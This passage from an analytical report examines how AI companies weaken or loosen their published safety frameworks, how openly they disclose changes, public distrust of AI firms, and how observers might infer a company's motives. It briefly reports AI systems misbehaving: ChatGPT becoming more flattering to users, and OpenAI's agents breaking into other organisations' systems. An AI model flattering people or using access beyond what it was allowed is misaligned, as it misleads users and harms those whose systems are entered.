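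By a standard statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the test assumes that the changes are independent, and changes in the same revision share a change log and often an author. Comparing whole revisions avoids this problem. In seven of the eight revisions for which companies had published an account, they were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. If they were equally likely to be less open about either, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. Some of those revisions also contained only two or four strengthenings, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

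Long explanations did little to make the changes clear. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not clearly announce 58 of its 86 changes. The number of separate items in a change log was a better guide to how much a company had disclosed than the log's length, although with only eight revisions this is a rough pattern. A redline solves most of the problem because it shows every edit, though it does not show which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

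Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta deleted a few words from its framework's scope statement. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and after the edit it covered only those that exceed them.

California's law on publishing changes took effect in January 2026, and companies have not become more open since. They did not clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law by. The law requires a justification, but a company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed. Zhu wants lawmakers to require companies to list every material change and state whether it loosens or tightens the rules.

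### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded 710 commitments from the documents. Zhu reviewed 244 of these codes individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 and changing one. Claude then coded everything three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments where any of these runs disagreed with the existing code, had fresh copies of Claude code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements. Finally, two other versions of Claude coded a sample of 50.

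These checks support the finding on weakening. The two other versions almost always matched Zhu on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In their sample, the weakening share was 77% for one version and 78% for the other, compared with Zhu's 85%.

They agreed much less about whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination also cut the share of changes that companies had left out altogether from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu decided that many apparent omissions were vague mentions, so the 30% figure is a matter of judgement. The 64% figure barely changed because it counts both omissions and vague mentions as unannounced.

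Zhu was the only person involved in the coding, and also wrote its rules, had a hypothesis and settled the disagreements. Several copies of Claude may have agreed with one another only because they read the documents in the same way. There was also a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and its framework accounts for more than a third of the changes to existing commitments. Claude does not seem to have favored Anthropic, given the 88% in the table. But having a few law students code the same sample would be a more convincing check, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

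### Weaker commitments without stated reasons

An earlier study reached a similar conclusion from a smaller set of changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

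Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while the study was under way. Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the changes. In February 2025 xAI had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also began to let comparisons with competitors' risks inform its decisions to release models.

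This detail is useful, but it does not independently confirm Zhu's figures, because Zhu covers the same two revisions and used some of the same examples to calibrate the coding. Stelling and colleagues also list mainly the changes that lowered a company's score, whereas Zhu counted 10 stronger commitments in the same xAI revision, along with 17 that were weakened, removed or relocated. In addition, the February text was a draft, which a company might reasonably consider less binding.

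Stelling and colleagues accept that some of these changes may reflect learning, but they complain that outsiders cannot tell because the companies gave no reasons. They contrast these companies with Anthropic, which explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause.

Their scores also show why nobody can count lowered standards by counting weakened rules. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Outsiders can see that a company has loosened a rule, but they have no published standard to compare the new rule with.

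### What texts cannot show about practice

A company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with careful staff and a vague framework would get a low score, while one that wrote strong commitments and ignored them could get a high score. By late 2026 OpenAI's practice seemed stricter than its published framework. In April 2025 its practice had fallen short of its written rules when ChatGPT became more flattering, although the rule against flattery had not changed.

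xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed to sharing its results. Its draft framework had also set limits on capability, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained them. The order of events is what critics of looser rules would expect to see, but it does not show why xAI removed the limits.

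Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure more systematically whether companies kept their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the US government, such as having outsiders test their models and protecting the models from theft. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had made the promises less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

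A low score means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence that a company kept its promises, not that they found it had broken them. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models, and 11 scored zero. Some may have had good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. But they made their promises in public, and outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what they promised.

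Any study of loosened rules has the same difficulty. Users are no worse off when a company weakens a commitment it never kept. They are worse off if it keeps the text but cuts the staff who enforce it, and comparing documents won't reveal those cuts.

### Trust in AI companies

Americans who hear that an AI company has loosened a safety rule usually already have a poor opinion of the company. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% trusted them a lot. A week earlier, Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

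Both polls followed a summer of news about OpenAI's agents breaking into other organisations' systems, which may have made the answers more pessimistic. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

Opinions of AI in general are less one-sided. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, although the figures depended on the wording. When the polling organisation Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and 9% said they were more excited. A sixth survey, reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found a near tie in early October, when 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably.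 The month before, the figures had been 42% and 51%.

People therefore seem to distrust those who run AI companies more than they dislike AI. A person can find ChatGPT useful and still doubt that OpenAI will put safety first.

The distrust also affects which policies people support. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Such a requirement would give outsiders the fixed standard that the companies' own frameworks lack. However, supporting a rule in a poll is easy, and the question did not measure how much delay or expense people would accept.

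None of these polls asked what people think when a company changes its rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) came a little closer by asking whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, but it averaged the answers with those to two other questions to measure general trust.

### How people judge a change of position

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people judge an AI company that loosens a safety rule. So Jang's prediction that people would see OpenAI's looser image rules as lower standards is untested, although the press reaction fits it. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments on politicians and managers.

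Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, ran 15 studies with 5,552 participants. In one, which Fradera (2018) describes in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a moral argument for the position ("it's a matter of justice") and others a practical one, such as the expense of changing the system. Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had changed sides.

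Participants found politicians who changed position after starting with a moral argument more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started with a practical one. Even people who fully agreed with the new position thought the change hypocritical. The pattern also appeared in business scenarios, including one about a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. The effect was modest, and some of the individual studies did not find it.

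Explanations helped only a little. Leaders looked braver when they described a personal experience that had changed their mind or blamed outside circumstances, but neither explanation made them look less hypocritical. Anthropic gave the second kind when it attributed the end of its promise to pause partly to careless competitors and an unfavourable political climate. If the finding carries over to companies, this explanation may have made Anthropic look braver but no less hypocritical.

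This finding may not apply to companies. A politician who changes sides on the death penalty has changed a moral belief, but a company may replace a crude filter with a better one without changing its beliefs. Participants also judged strangers from a few lines of text, whereas a company's users know its products and can see what the new rule does.

Fritz (2023) raises a related objection in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, arguing that the studies leave out the details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. For an AI company, these details might include whether the change came just before a product launch, whether the company had said beforehand what would change its mind, and whether it also tightened a rule when the evidence supported doing so. London Business School's *When leaders change their minds*, which describes research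 by Daniel Effron and others, also says that people find some inconsistency understandable and condemn only some of it as hypocrisy.

The experiments suggest that how a company first describes a rule affects how people judge later changes to it. Kreps and colleagues found that people treat a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a practical one. A company should therefore find it easier to change a rule if it called the rule its best current estimate and said when it would review it than if it presented the rule as a matter of conscience. This favours the language of iterative deployment, under which rules are provisional from the start.

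Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring at first but end up looking worse if they change their minds. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. As with the lawsuits over published rules, outsiders could lose the firm promises that are easiest to check.

People saw hypocrisy in a change of position even when they agreed with the new one. An outcry over a looser AI rule is therefore weak evidence that the company has lowered its standard, because some people would complain about a good correction too. An outcry that fades does not show that the company was right, either.

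### Working out why a company loosened a rule

An observer can better judge why a rule was loosened by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. In an invented example, a company that used to refuse all questions about prescription drug doses now answers most of them. It may have learned that the old rule was too strict, or it may have given in to commercial pressure. At first the observer considers these equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.

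Suppose companies under pressure loosen a rule like this twice as often as companies learning from use, since learning also leads to some tighter rules. Learning that the company has loosened the rule should then double the odds that it is under pressure rather than learning from use, from even to 2 to 1.

The company then publishes the results of a pilot in which pharmacists checked a random sample of the answers, and it reports the dangerous mistakes along with the good answers. Suppose a company that was really learning would be four times as likely to publish such evidence as one that had given in to pressure. The odds then shift by a factor of four, from 2 to 1 for pressure to 2 to 1 for learning.

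A company's silence is also informative. Suppose the factor of four arises because 60% of learning companies publish such evidence and only 15% of pressured ones do. Then 40% of learning companies and 85% of pressured ones publish nothing, so silence raises the odds of pressure from 2:1 to just over 4:1.

The observer's opinion of the company matters as well. The table shows how likely three observers would think it that the company was learning.

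| Observer | At first | After the rule is loosened | If the company publishes its evidence | If it publishes nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusting | 75% | 60% | 86% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Distrustful | 25% | 14% | 40% | 7% |

All three observers reason the same way from the same facts, but after seeing fairly strong evidence, the distrustful one still thinks pressure is the more likely explanation. To bring that observer to even odds, the company would need evidence six times as likely under learning as under pressure. Three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a company that wants most people to believe it may need to publish considerably more evidence than a neutral reader would need.

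The factor of four is the most important number in the example, and publishing something is not enough to justify it, because a company under pressure can hire good writers. If 90% of learning companies and 75% of pressured ones would publish a thoughtful explanation, reading one should raise the neutral observer's estimate that the company is learning only from 33% to about 38%. Evidence is stronger when it could have embarrassed the company. OpenAI's test of longer GPT-3 outputs came closer to providing such evidence than Jang's essay did, because the test could have shown that the old limit was working.

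Nobody has measured the factor of two either. It can't be taken from the finding that 75% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings, because that figure does not distinguish companies under heavy pressure from companies under light pressure. If both kinds loosen their rules equally often, the fact that a company loosened a rule is no evidence about the reason. A researcher could estimate the factor by checking whether companies loosen more rules in the weeks before a major launch, or just after a competitor's launch, than at other times.

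The observer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the company publishes a report and five newspapers repeat its figures, all six count as one piece of evidence. The two explanations can both be true, since a company may learn that a rule is too strict while a rival is taking its customers.

Whether the company had lowered its standard depends on whether the pharmacists found more dangerous answers than the company had previously been willing to accept. Even knowing the motive would not settle that question.
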